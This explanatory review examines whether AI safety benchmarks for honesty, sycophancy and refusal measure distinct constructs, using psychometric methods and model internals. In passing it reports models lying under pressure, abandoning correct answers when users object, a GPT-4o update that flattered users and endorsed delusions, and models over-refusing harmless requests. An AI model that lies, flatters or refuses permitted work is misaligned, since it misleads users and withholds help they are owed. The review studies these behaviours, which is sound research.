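# Using shared internal components to test whether safety benchmarks measure different things

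## How can anyone tell what a safety benchmark measures?

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring a language model's responses. Developers, auditors and regulators use the scores to compare models and decide whether a model is fit for release. Each score is labelled with a property, such as honesty, sycophancy, refusal or privacy, that nobody can observe directly. Evaluators can observe only the model's text, and the same text can have more than one cause. Psychologists have worked on this problem with their own tests since the 1950s, and researchers who study AI evaluation have adopted their methods. Researchers can also look inside a language model, as psychologists never could with the people they tested, to see whether benchmarks with different labels depend on the same internal parts.

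### Three labels and one possible cause

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) test honesty in *The MASK Benchmark* by starting with a proposition that has a known answer, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). They ask the model about it neutrally several times and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. They then use a separate prompt to create a situation in which a false statement would serve some other goal. If the model's statement under this pressure contradicts its belief, they count it as a lie.

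Sycophancy, which means seeking human approval in unwanted ways, has a simpler test. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked assistants factual questions and then expressed doubt about the answers. In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020. The user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model apologised and changed its answer to India.

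Refusal benchmarks consist of requests that a model should refuse, and a model fails if it helps. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied five of these benchmarks in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*. They describe a recurring type of prompt in which the user asks for ways "I could" use phone calls to obtain personal details.

Suppose a model has one strong tendency, to produce whatever the user seems to want. It supplies the false statement because the user has a use for it, drops its answer of China because the user sounds doubtful, and explains the phone calls because the user asked. A table of results would list this one tendency as three separate weaknesses.

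OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model try to please users, not only by flattering them but also by stoking anger and encouraging impulsive acts. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that the model endorsed harmful and delusional statements, and quotes OpenAI's description of the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous". An evaluator could file the behaviour produced by this one update under sycophancy, harmfulness or dishonesty. The episode is an anecdote, and it does not establish that all of the behaviour had a single cause.

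The reverse problem, in which one label covers several causes, is just as common. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) argues that a model that abandons a correct answer may simply have been unsure of it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) explains that an answer changes only when the user's influence outweighs how firmly the model held it, so the rate of changed answers depends on both.

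MASK's headline honesty score mixes honesty with evasiveness and knowledge. The score is one minus the share of items on which the model lies, so a refusal helps it as much as a true statement does. In the 2025 results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B lied at similar rates, on 26.6% and 28.0% of items, but Claude made an explicitly honest statement on 47.6% of items and Llama on only 21.6%. Llama 3.2 1B had the lowest lie rate, 13.1%, most likely because such a small model often has no consistent belief to contradict. Ren and colleagues also provide a corrected score that leaves out items on which the model has no consistent belief.

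### Constructs, and two kinds of evidence about them

Psychologists call a property like honesty a *construct*. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines it as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". For AI, *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a construct with a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly. For example, sycophancy is a construct, and the share of answers that a model changes after "Are you sure?" is a criterion. *Construct validity* is the degree to which the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct.

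Cronbach and Meehl illustrate that step with an imaginary test. Scores on it correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rank people in exactly the same order, and 0 means no relation.) The test could measure proneness to anxiety, or it could measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. It also correlates at .45 with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness and at .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The whole pattern, including the near-absent correlations, supports anxiety over ambition in a way that no single correlation could.

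Campbell and Fiske (1959) turned the idea into a procedure in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. *Convergent validity* is evidence that measures of the same construct agree, and they insisted that these measures be as independent of each other as possible. *Discriminant validity* is evidence that measures of different constructs can be told apart. A test can fail by correlating too strongly with a test meant to measure something else.

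Convergence between safety benchmarks can't be assumed, even when they share a label. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) lists several that are labeled as sycophancy benchmarks. SycEval uses scripted, escalating objections to the model's answers, ELEPHANT measures excessive protection of the user's self-image, and BrokenMath puts a false premise in a mathematical proof. They might all measure one construct, but this has to be tested.

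Campbell and Fiske also treated every test as a combination of a construct and a method. Scores vary partly because people differ in the construct and partly because they differ in how they respond to the format, the rater or the apparatus. The second part, called *method variance*, makes measures that share a format or scoring procedure agree even when they measure different constructs. Detecting it requires at least two constructs and two methods.

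### Reading a multitrait-multimethod matrix

For example, a researcher could measure two constructs, honesty and resistance to sycophancy, using two methods: multiple-choice questions with an answer key, and free-text answers judged by a second language model. This would give four benchmarks, with higher scores meaning better behaviour. The researcher would run all four on the same 40 models and correlate the scores for every pair of benchmarks. The numbers in this example are invented.

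| | Honesty, multiple choice | Sycophancy, multiple choice | Honesty, free text | Sycophancy, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Honesty, multiple choice** | (.90) | | | |
| **Sycophancy, multiple choice** | .50 | (.85) | | |
| **Honesty, free text** | .60 | .20 | (.88) | |
| **Sycophancy, free text** | .25 | .55 | .45 | (.86) |

The values in brackets are reliabilities, which measure how well a benchmark's results agree across two runs. Agreement between methods is .60 for the two honesty benchmarks and .55 for the two sycophancy benchmarks. Both values are well above zero, which is the convergent evidence.

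For distinctness, compare those two figures with the rest. Honesty and sycophancy correlate at only .20 and .25 when the formats differ, so a benchmark agrees much better with its namesake than with a benchmark that shares neither its construct nor its method. A harder comparison is with the .50 and .45 for honesty and sycophancy in the same format. The namesakes still win, but narrowly. Method variance is the gap between the two sets of honesty-sycophancy correlations. They rise from about .22 to about .48 when the benchmarks share a format, and the constructs have not changed. (Campbell and Fiske also wanted constructs to relate to each other in the same pattern whatever the method, a requirement that needs three constructs or more.)

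If the two benchmarks for each trait instead correlated at .30, while honesty and sycophancy benchmarks that shared a format correlated at .70, the benchmarks would mostly rank models by how they handle the format. If all six correlations were near .75, the full matrix would give no reason to believe that honesty and sycophancy were different things. Readers would miss this if a paper reported only the correlation between the two honesty benchmarks, which would look impressive on its own.

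In real matrices, different traits measured by the same method often correlate more strongly than the same trait measured by different methods. Campbell and Fiske reprinted data from 1934 in which schoolchildren rated one another and also took a word-association test. Peer ratings of honesty correlated at .74 with peer ratings of courtesy, but at only .12 with honesty on the association test. The association test's low reliability (.38) limits the second correlation but doesn't fully explain why it was so low. When rating their peers, the children seem mostly to have recorded whom they liked.

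Khan and Hadfield-Menell built a matrix of this kind for refusal, with ten categories of harm as the constructs, five benchmarks as the methods and 13 open models as the test-takers. For fraud, agreement between benchmarks on the ranking of models was .842, slightly above the .813 agreement between fraud and other harms within a single benchmark. For privacy, the figures were .290 and .685, so a model's rank depended more on the choice of benchmark than on anything the benchmarks' privacy categories had in common. Only four of the ten categories passed, all by small margins. With 13 models, three of them altered to stop refusing, a margin of .03 is weak evidence, but the much larger privacy gap is stronger evidence.

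The same study shows how much a benchmark's results can depend on the scoring method. The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark rated 97% of responses to its own prompts unsafe. When Khan and Hadfield-Menell ran the same responses through JailbreakBench's scorer, which checks for specific harmful detail, it rated about 12% unsafe. Sometimes a score can have almost nothing to do with what the benchmark is meant to measure. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) reports that in one part of MSSBench, which tests whether models recognise unsafe situations in pictures, a rule that used only image size reached 82.3% accuracy, equalling or beating six of seven commercial models.

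### How often benchmark authors check

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. They found that 78.2% of the benchmark papers defined the phenomenon they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so about 41% of all the papers had a widely agreed definition. One example they give of a contested term is "harmlessness".

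Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and even an argument that the tasks reflected real work could count. About a third (35.2%) compared the new benchmark with others for similar phenomena, which is the closest thing to a check of convergent validity in these figures. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

These percentages describe benchmarks in general. Only 8.1% of the sample, or about 36 papers, covered alignment, and the review left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which is a significant gap for safety. Agreement between reviewers who coded the same paper was only moderate. Still, nothing suggests that safety benchmarks do better. Even in psychology, few researchers follow the advice of 1955, and the validity of many popular measures is unknown, according to Schimmack's *The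 Validation Crisis in Psychology*.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares 56 benchmarks across 53 models. Like all such comparisons, it doesn't look at what happens inside the models. If honesty and sycophancy scores rise and fall together, the cause might be one underlying tendency, or two that developers happen to improve at the same time.

### The parts of a language model

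Anyone who has a language model's weights can record all of its internal activations while it answers a benchmark. Nobody could do this with the neurons of a student taking an exam in 1955, when Cronbach and Meehl expected physiology to play only a minor part in validating tests.

The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the small open models in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, each vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through 32 layers. The numbers the model computes along the way are called *activations*, and they change with the input, unlike the model's weights, which are fixed by training.

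Each token's vector works as a running total, and the name for this total is the *residual stream*. A layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer performs two steps on a vector *x*:

*x* ← *x* + (sum of the outputs of the attention heads)

*x* ← *x* + (output of the MLP block)

An *attention head* moves information between tokens. It assigns a weight to each earlier token and brings information over in proportion to those weights. For example, a head could carry the doubt in "I don't think that's right" forward to where the model's next answer begins. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, with 32 in each layer.

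An *MLP block* (multilayer perceptron) works on one token's vector at a time. It consists of *neurons*, and this model has 14,336 of them per layer. Each neuron computes a number from the vector, scales its own fixed pattern by that number, and adds the result to the stream. Heads, MLP blocks and neurons are all *components*, which are parts that a researcher can measure or alter separately.

Because everything passes through the stream as a sum, information can lie along a *direction* rather than in any one component. A direction is a vector in the space of activations along which two kinds of input or output differ. If *d* is a direction of length 1, the product *x* · *d* gives the position of an activation *x* along it. Ren and colleagues ran models under a template that called for honesty and one that called for dishonesty, took the difference between the activations, and trained the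 models to shift along it. This raised honesty on MASK by 13.1% for Llama 2 13B and by 6.6% for Llama 2 7B. For the 7B model, a plain instruction to be honest worked better, with a gain of 12.2%.

Single neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to many unrelated things. To address this, researchers train a separate network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned dictionary. Each direction is called a *feature*, and researchers label it by looking at the texts on which it is active. These labels are human guesses, so their validity is also a small concern.

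*Post-training* turns a pretrained model, which predicts the next token in ordinary text, into an assistant. Sharma and colleagues describe a procedure in which people choose between pairs of responses, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning pushes the assistant towards responses that the preference model rates highly. This process could plausibly produce a tendency to please. In 15,000 such comparisons, Sharma and colleagues found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred, though truthfulness helped as well. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows this claim, finding that preferred responses are only somewhat more validating on average and that the largest margins often occur where agreement is appropriate. Some of the tendency may also begin before post-training. *Locating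 Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites work that found a sycophancy direction very early in the pretraining of OLMo 3, an open model, and found it unchanged in the finished assistant.

Researchers can use these parts to test the suspicion that a single tendency to please is behind both behaviors. The heads and directions behind a false statement about the poverty rate may or may not be the ones behind the switch from China to India. The two tasks certainly share some parts, because both require the model to read English and answer a question. This raises the question of whether two benchmarks that rely on the same parts measure the same thing.

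## What do correlations between benchmark scores show?

Almost all the evidence on whether benchmarks measure different things comes from comparing scores across models, so a test based on internal components is useful only if it adds to that evidence. In one of the widest comparisons to include safety, Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks to see how similarly the benchmarks ranked them.

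Benchmark papers describe their aims inconsistently, so the researchers sorted the benchmarks under eleven broader labels. For example, they labelled both a test of "safety discrimination capabilities" and a "content safety dataset" as safety detection. None of the eleven labels is honesty. TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions, was labelled knowledge. The only sycophancy benchmark was labelled unsafe behaviour, as was a test of knowledge useful for building weapons. The study therefore can't show whether honesty and sycophancy are distinct, but it does show how reliable safety labels are in general.

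The analysis excluded eight benchmarks. On four of them, the best model scored barely higher than the median model. The other four mostly measured whether models kept to an answer format. The instructions for one of these, bAbI, required a one-word reply, but 52 of its 1,000 items had two-word answers such as "west north", and 47 of the models scored zero on all 52.

Desai and colleagues computed a Spearman correlation for every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks. This measures how similarly two benchmarks rank the models, ignoring the size of the differences in score. Capability benchmarks with the same label consistently ranked the models similarly. The correlation between safety benchmarks with the same label was .29 lower on average, and many pairs labelled refusal, bias or safety detection had correlations near or below zero. The gap between capability and safety benchmarks was .21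 among models released before October 2024 and .38 among later ones, so old, weak models don't explain it.

With summarisation excluded, a reasoning benchmark agreed with a knowledge benchmark about as well as with another reasoning benchmark, so the capability labels mostly lack discriminant validity. The safety labels often have the opposite problem, a lack of convergent validity.

### One trait or two?

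Two models can each answer half of a benchmark correctly and get different items right, which a comparison of total scores would miss. For the 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong items, Desai and colleagues therefore also tried to predict individual answers. They used the simplest model from item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that deals with single test questions:

P(model *m* gets item *i* right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ₘ* − *bᵢ*))

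Here θ*ₘ* is the model's level on some trait and *bᵢ* is the item's difficulty. The model has a 50% chance of success when the two are equal and a 73% chance when θ*ₘ* is one unit higher than *bᵢ*.

For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers fitted this formula twice, once with a single θ per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate θ for each. They hid a fifth of the answers and compared how well the two versions predicted them. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two θs predict no better than one, the results are no evidence that the benchmarks measure different things.

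| Pairs of benchmarks | Mean gain in AUC from using two traits |
|---|---|
| Capability, same label | .012 |
| Knowledge with reasoning | .011 |
| Safety, same label | .032 |
| Refusal with refusal | .021 |
| Over-refusal with over-refusal | .010 |
| Refusal with over-refusal | .062 |

Refusal and over-refusal had the largest gain of any pair of labels. Over-refusal benchmarks contain harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, and a model fails by declining them. Models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal, with a mean correlation of −.42.

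Desai and colleagues treat this as a success for the labels, since over-refusal benchmarks are meant to measure something that refusal benchmarks miss. But the single-trait formula only allows success to rise with θ on both benchmarks, so it can't describe one trait that helps on the first and hurts on the second. Under this formula, a test of how warm a room is and a test of how cold it is would also need two traits, though both measure temperature. The researchers knew about this limitation and reversed the scores of privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks to avoid it, but they describe no reversal for over-refusal.

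*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) supports the single-trait reading. Across eight safety benchmarks and 134 models, it finds that three factors, or underlying traits, account for 77% of the variation in the models' estimated abilities. Two refusal benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, sit at one end of the first factor and an over-refusal benchmark, OR-Bench-Hard, sits at the other, which suggests a single scale of strictness. But a correlation of −.42 is far from −1, so some models must be both strict with harmful requests and relaxed with harmless ones.

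The same analysis gives less support for using refusal as a label. Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that a responsible model should decline, shares a factor with TruthfulQA, and that factor is almost unrelated to strictness (.01).

### The pull of general capability

Safety scores can also correlate because more capable models do better at most things. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran the first large study of this in *Safetywashing*. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on capability benchmarks such as MMLU (exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics), put each benchmark on the same scale, and found the weighted sum of scores that varied most across models. This sum, the first principal component, captured about 71% of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score. They then correlated it with safety scores, all set so that higher meant safer.

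ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, correlated with capability at .82, and TruthfulQA at .81. For comparison, American students' mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two university entrance exams, correlate at about .82. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, which lets a developer present a more capable model as a safer one, a practice Ren and colleagues call *safetywashing*. They also describe it as a case of the *jangle fallacy*, the belief that two things must differ because they have different names.

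By contrast, resistance to three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals) correlated with capability at between −.28 and −.43. Scores on the sycophancy benchmark correlated with capability at −.67, so more capable models tended to give in to users more. Ren and colleagues count anything below .40 as low, including negative values, so they class sycophancy among the benchmarks that are safe from safetywashing. That is fair for their purpose, because a developer can't improve the score just by building a bigger model. But −.67 is a strong correlation, and its sign doesn't matter for discriminant validity.

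A raw correlation between two safety benchmarks could be misleading because both may correlate with capability. If TruthfulQA and the sycophancy benchmark were related only through capability, their expected correlation would be roughly the product of their correlations with capability, .81 × −.67 = −.54. An evaluator might conclude from this that truthfulness and resistance to sycophancy are opposed. By the same arithmetic, TruthfulQA and ETHICS would correlate at about .67 even if they shared nothing specific to honesty or morals.

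Scores on BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, can also reflect reasoning ability. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy's correlation with reasoning benchmarks was .15 higher (95% interval .07 to .23) than its correlation with other bias benchmarks. Bias benchmarks correlate poorly with each other, so that correlation is easy to exceed, but the result still matters in practice because, according to the same study, BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark in the release reports for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

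Not every recent safety benchmark correlates strongly with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what AI agents are inclined to do in areas such as cybersecurity, reports a correlation of only about .10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. LMArena ratings are an imperfect measure of capability, though, since they correlated with the capability score at .62 in *Safetywashing*.

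### Is the general factor just model size?

Capability itself might be a stand-in for something simpler. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined this with 4,395 open models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. The starting point was a standard latent factor model:

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

A model's scores *x* are weighted sums of a few unobserved abilities *f*, plus errors *e* that are specific to each subtask. The weights *L* describe how much each ability matters for each subtask. *Safetywashing* uses principal components, which have no such error term, so quirks of individual benchmarks end up in the estimated abilities.

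One factor accounted for 72% of the subtasks' shared variance, and it rose with the number of parameters in the model. Earlier researchers had named a similar factor "artificial general ability". Kearns argues that it mostly reflects model size, and proposes a "structured capabilities model" that allows abilities to depend on the logarithm of the parameter count. It also stretches the scores near the bottom and top of the range, where guessing and perfect marks compress them. No single factor dominates in this version, and the three largest account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

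The stretching seems to be the main reason the big factor disappeared. When Kearns applied it without any information about size, the split was almost the same (41%, 37% and 14%), so the disappearance is weak evidence that the factor represented size. The new model predicted unseen subtasks better on average than a method based on principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant.

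In a simpler and more informative calculation in the thesis, Kearns found that the average correlation between subtasks fell from .64 to .48 when controlling for size. Size therefore explains part of the agreement between benchmarks, but much of it remains unexplained. It is unknown whether the same holds for safety, since none of the 19 subtasks tests it.

### Format and scoring

Desai and colleagues looked for method variance by comparing how well a shared label and a shared format predict the correlation between two benchmarks. They sorted the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks into three formats: multiple choice, free text checked against a key, and free text scored by another language model. Sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a label (.275 against .138). When they reduced the formats to two, model-judged and everything else, the effect of format rose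 to .526 and the effect of label fell to about zero (−.058).

This is weaker evidence against the labels than it looks. Every model-judged benchmark in the regression tests refusal, and all but one of the refusal benchmarks use a judge, so the regression has little data for separating the two. It can use only the one exception, in which models pick between two options instead of writing a reply, and the pairs of reasoning and comprehension benchmarks, which share a format and rank models alike anyway. The result is compatible with a large format effect, but it doesn't show that refusal is only an effect of the judge.

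The bias benchmarks allow a better comparison because several of them report separate scores for race and gender. The race and gender scores from a single benchmark agreed far more than the gender scores from two different benchmarks did, by .72 on average. Two benchmarks' gender scores should agree with each other if they measure gender bias. In its study of refusal benchmarks, *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) combined each of five sets of harmful prompts with each of five scoring procedures. Changing the scoring procedure altered the results more than changing the prompts did. The choice of benchmark most affected the ranks of middling models and of models fine-tuned for a particular field.

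The formula used to score answers can change what a benchmark appears to measure. Ren and colleagues scored the same answers for calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, in two standard ways. The Brier score correlated with accuracy at .96, while root-mean-square calibration error correlated with it at .20. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration term and a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, and the second term accounts for most of the difference in scores between models.

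Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a similar split in R-Judge, which asks models whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. F1 had a correlation of .76 with MMLU scores, but the share of harmless records that models correctly judged safe had a correlation of only .16. A program that always answered "unsafe" would get an F1 of .690, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

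Method variance may also explain why *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion to Desai and colleagues. It reports that 37 alignment behaviours, including honesty and resistance to manipulation, form a general factor. It measured all 37 within one framework, whereas Desai and colleagues used benchmarks from many separate teams, each with its own prompts and scorers. A common framework removes irrelevant differences between scores, but it can also make scores correlate for reasons unrelated to alignment.

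### Comparing benchmarks through ordinary text

Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild*, tried to avoid the effect of format by using a second kind of data. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text, and it is low when the model has learned from similar material. They measured the perplexity of 32 models on billions of tokens of web pages, books, code and other ordinary text. For each of 89 benchmarks, they looked for tokens that the high-scoring models predicted well and the low-scoring models predicted badly. They kept the best candidates, about 17 million, and added them to a regression one at a time, as long as each improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. The few tokens selected this way are the benchmark's *signature*.

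To compare two benchmarks, they averaged each model's perplexity over each benchmark's signature, after adjusting for how well the model predicts text in general. They then correlated the two sets of averages across the 32 models. Two benchmarks overlap on this measure if the same models predict both signatures unusually poorly.

Score correlations were high for almost all pairs of benchmarks, and they varied with the source and format of the questions. Scores on MMLU's history questions correlated more strongly with scores on its chemistry questions than with scores on a history benchmark from another source. Source and format had no significant effect on signature overlap, which averaged .285 for benchmarks with the same function and .105 for benchmarks with different functions. The overlap between mathematics and logic, which plausibly draw on related skills, was .21.

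The method is promising, but it still depends on benchmark scores, because they determine which tokens enter the signature. With 32 models and millions of candidate tokens, some tokens will fit the scores by chance, although Wu and colleagues report that their results held up when they tested for this. The signatures are also hard to interpret. Those for knowledge benchmarks tend to concern the subject being tested, but those for logical reasoning have little visible connection to logic. Logic benchmarks overlapped more with instruction-following benchmarks than benchmarks of the same function did with each other. That could mean that logic tests depend heavily on following instructions, or that the signatures reflect something else.

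### What correlations leave open

Correlations estimated from a small number of models are imprecise. With 13 independent models, an observed correlation of .50 is compatible with a true value from about −.07 to .82. With 53 models, the range is still .27 to .68. Models also aren't independent, since those from one developer often share training data and methods, so Desai and colleagues resampled whole model families when they estimated their uncertainty.

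In Wang and colleagues' study, an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, disappeared with more models. The correlation was −.64 across seven models but .02 across 18. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least .50, positive or negative. Leaving out one developer's models changed the 18-model correlation to between −.22 and .39, depending on the developer.

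Testing more models would not remove the general factor. Desai and colleagues did not adjust for it, and they suggest that future studies subtract the first principal component from every score. This would help with benchmarks that unintentionally measure capability. But some safety properties plausibly include capability. For instance, a model needs knowledge to avoid repeating misconceptions, so a correction that removes everything related to knowledge would remove part of what TruthfulQA is meant to measure.

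Weak correlation between benchmarks can also be harmless. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. It adds up five signs, including heart rate and breathing, and the signs don't have to correlate for the total to be useful. "Safe" and "unbiased" may describe totals of this kind. Two privacy benchmarks could then correlate weakly because one tests whether a model leaks memorised email addresses and the other tests whether it understands when sharing information is appropriate. The low correlation would be a good reason not to substitute one for the other, but it wouldn't make either invalid.

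The hardest problem is that correlations across models describe differences between models, while whether two benchmarks measure the same construct depends partly on what happens inside each model. If every assistant flattered its users to the same degree, sycophancy scores would correlate with nothing, even if the same mechanism produced both flattery and lies. The −.42 correlation between refusal and over-refusal is also ambiguous. Each model might have a single threshold for caution, which some developers set higher than others. Or it might have separate mechanisms for detecting harm and reacting to alarming words, which developers tend to strengthen together. More scores of the same kind can't easily distinguish these explanations. Kearns makes the same point about capability factors and suggests that researchers instead intervene on the circuits linked to an ability and observe what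 changes.

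## Why would shared components be evidence about constructs?

Using circuits to settle a question about scores assumes that how a model produces an answer matters for what the answer measures. Susan Embretson made this assumption part of psychometrics in *Construct Validity* (1983), which divides the evidence about a test into two kinds. *Nomothetic span* is the pattern of a test's correlations with other measures. *Construct representation* is an account of the processes, strategies and knowledge that people use to answer its questions. A test can have one without the other. For example, scores on a wordy mathematics test might correlate well with school marks even though many pupils fail it because they can't follow the sentences.

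Correlations between benchmarks are evidence of nomothetic span. Identifying which attention heads a model relies on when it abandons a correct answer is a way to study construct representation.

### Causes and correlations

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, went further than Embretson. On their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They conclude that to validate a test, researchers should study the processes through which the attribute affects the scores rather than the attribute's relations with other attributes.

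Borsboom's dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (2003), uses two examples to explain why a correlation can't take the place of a cause. The loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning may correlate perfectly, since both depend on the strength and distance of the discharge, but a microphone that records the thunder doesn't measure the brightness of the lightning. In the second example, a metre stick correctly measures a set of rods that are all the same length, but its readings correlate with nothing because they don't vary. Similarly, if a group of assistants all flattered their users equally, a sycophancy benchmark could measure their flattery accurately even though its scores wouldn't correlate with anything.

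The dissertation also argues against the older idea that a construct can be identified by its place in a network of correlations. If we define intelligence as whatever correlates with more general knowledge and less criminal behaviour, many other things fit the definition. Safety has the same problem, because a property that makes models keep their answers under pressure could be honesty, confidence or stubbornness.

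Most measurement specialists don't accept the causal definition. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the more common view, endorsed by professional organisations for educational and psychological testing, is that validity depends on the claims people make from a test's scores. The causal definition also has the awkward consequence, which Borsboom accepts, that validity has no degrees. A benchmark on which honesty made a small difference and answer format made a large one would still be valid for honesty. How well it measured honesty would be a separate question, which evaluators also need to answer. But the case for looking inside models doesn't require the causal definition. On the common view, too, a claim that a score reflects honesty becomes doubtful if the model's answers turn out to depend on something else.

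### Common causes and composites

Some labels don't imply a common mechanism. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, contrast dominance with socioeconomic status. Psychologists treat dominance as a *common cause* of the answers on a questionnaire: dominant people are more likely to agree that they would make good military leaders and that they try to control others. Socioeconomic status is a *composite* of income, education and neighbourhood, so a pay rise increases a person's status without having been caused by it. The dissertation suggests calling the construction of such a score "indexing" rather than "measurement", and treats the choice of what goes into it as a matter of convention and usefulness.

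"Overall safety" is a composite. Training a model to refuse more requests for help with weapons raises its overall safety but may not change how it handles private data. There is no reason to expect one set of heads to be responsible for both, so finding no overlap between the heads responsible for each would not reveal a fault in the index. The index could still be a bad one, for example if it gave too much weight to refusals, but that depends on what the index is for.

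People use the label "sycophancy" to explain behaviour as well as to summarise it. If one tendency to please causes a model both to drop correct answers and to praise weak essays, then weakening that tendency should reduce both. If sycophancy is only a name for a collection of habits, a developer could remove one habit and leave the other unchanged. An intervention could therefore distinguish between these possibilities even where both would produce the same correlations.

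Statistical summaries of scores can hide this difference. A first principal component, such as the capability score in *Safetywashing*, is a composite computed from the scores. It may track a common cause of those scores, but it can't be that cause itself. Borsboom (2006) complained that psychologists still relied mainly on internal consistency coefficients, principal components and a look over the correlation matrix, much as they had in the 1950s. Studies of AI benchmarks often begin with the same tools.

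### Thomson's dice

Correlations can suggest a common cause where there is none. In the early twentieth century, the British psychologist Charles Spearman argued that a regular pattern in the correlations between mental tests proved that a single general ability exists. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, produced the same pattern with dice.

Thomson imagined a class of 36 boys taking ten tests. For each boy, he and his students threw 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards one test only, and the other 36 counted towards several, but never more than five. A boy's score on a test was the total of the dice that counted towards it. Nothing was common to all ten tests, yet the correlations passed Spearman's check for a general factor. The check gave an average of 1.04, where a general factor should give 1. Thomson said this showed that Spearman's calculations couldn't tell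 one general factor from many overlapping smaller ones, but didn't disprove general ability.

The same reasoning gives a formula for benchmarks. Suppose that a model's score on benchmark A is the sum of contributions from *a* components, that its score on benchmark B is the sum of contributions from *b* components, and that *s* components contribute to both. Suppose also that each contribution varies across models by the same amount, with variance *v*, and that the contributions vary independently. Variances of independent quantities add, so the variance of A is *av* and the variance of B is *bv*. Only the shared components make the two scores move together, so the covariance is *sv*. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances:

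r = *sv* / √(*av* × *bv*) = *s* / √(*ab*)

If two tests each draw on 20 components and share 10 of them, their correlation is 10/20, or .50. In one of Thomson's own examples, tests with 20 and 21 dice share five, which gives a correlation of .244. Under these assumptions, we would have little reason to examine a model's internal components, because we could calculate the overlap from the scores.

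The assumption of independence does most of the work. Take two benchmarks with 20 components each and none in common, and let every pair among the 40 components have a correlation of .1 across models. Common training could plausibly cause this, since a developer with more or better post-training data may strengthen many components at once. Setting *v* to 1, the arithmetic is:

covariance of A and B = 20 × 20 × .1 = 40

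variance of A = variance of B = 20 + (20 × 19 × .1) = 58

r = 40 / 58 = .69

So two benchmarks with no components in common correlate more strongly than the earlier pair, which shared half of theirs. If these benchmarks also shared 10 components, the covariance would be 10 + (390 × .1) = 49 and the correlation would be .84. Sharing half the components would then raise the correlation only from .69 to .84, which would be hard to detect with a few dozen models. With larger sets, even weaker correlations between components are enough to produce this problem. Two separate sets of 500 components, with a correlation of just .01 between any two components, would produce scores that correlate at .83.

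The formula leaves a lot out. The effects of a network's components don't simply add up, because later layers use what earlier ones have written to the residual stream. It also isn't obvious what it means for "the same" component to vary across models. Head 12 of layer 14 in one model has no particular counterpart in another model that a different company trained from scratch, so a component here has to mean a part with a given function, wherever it is in the network.

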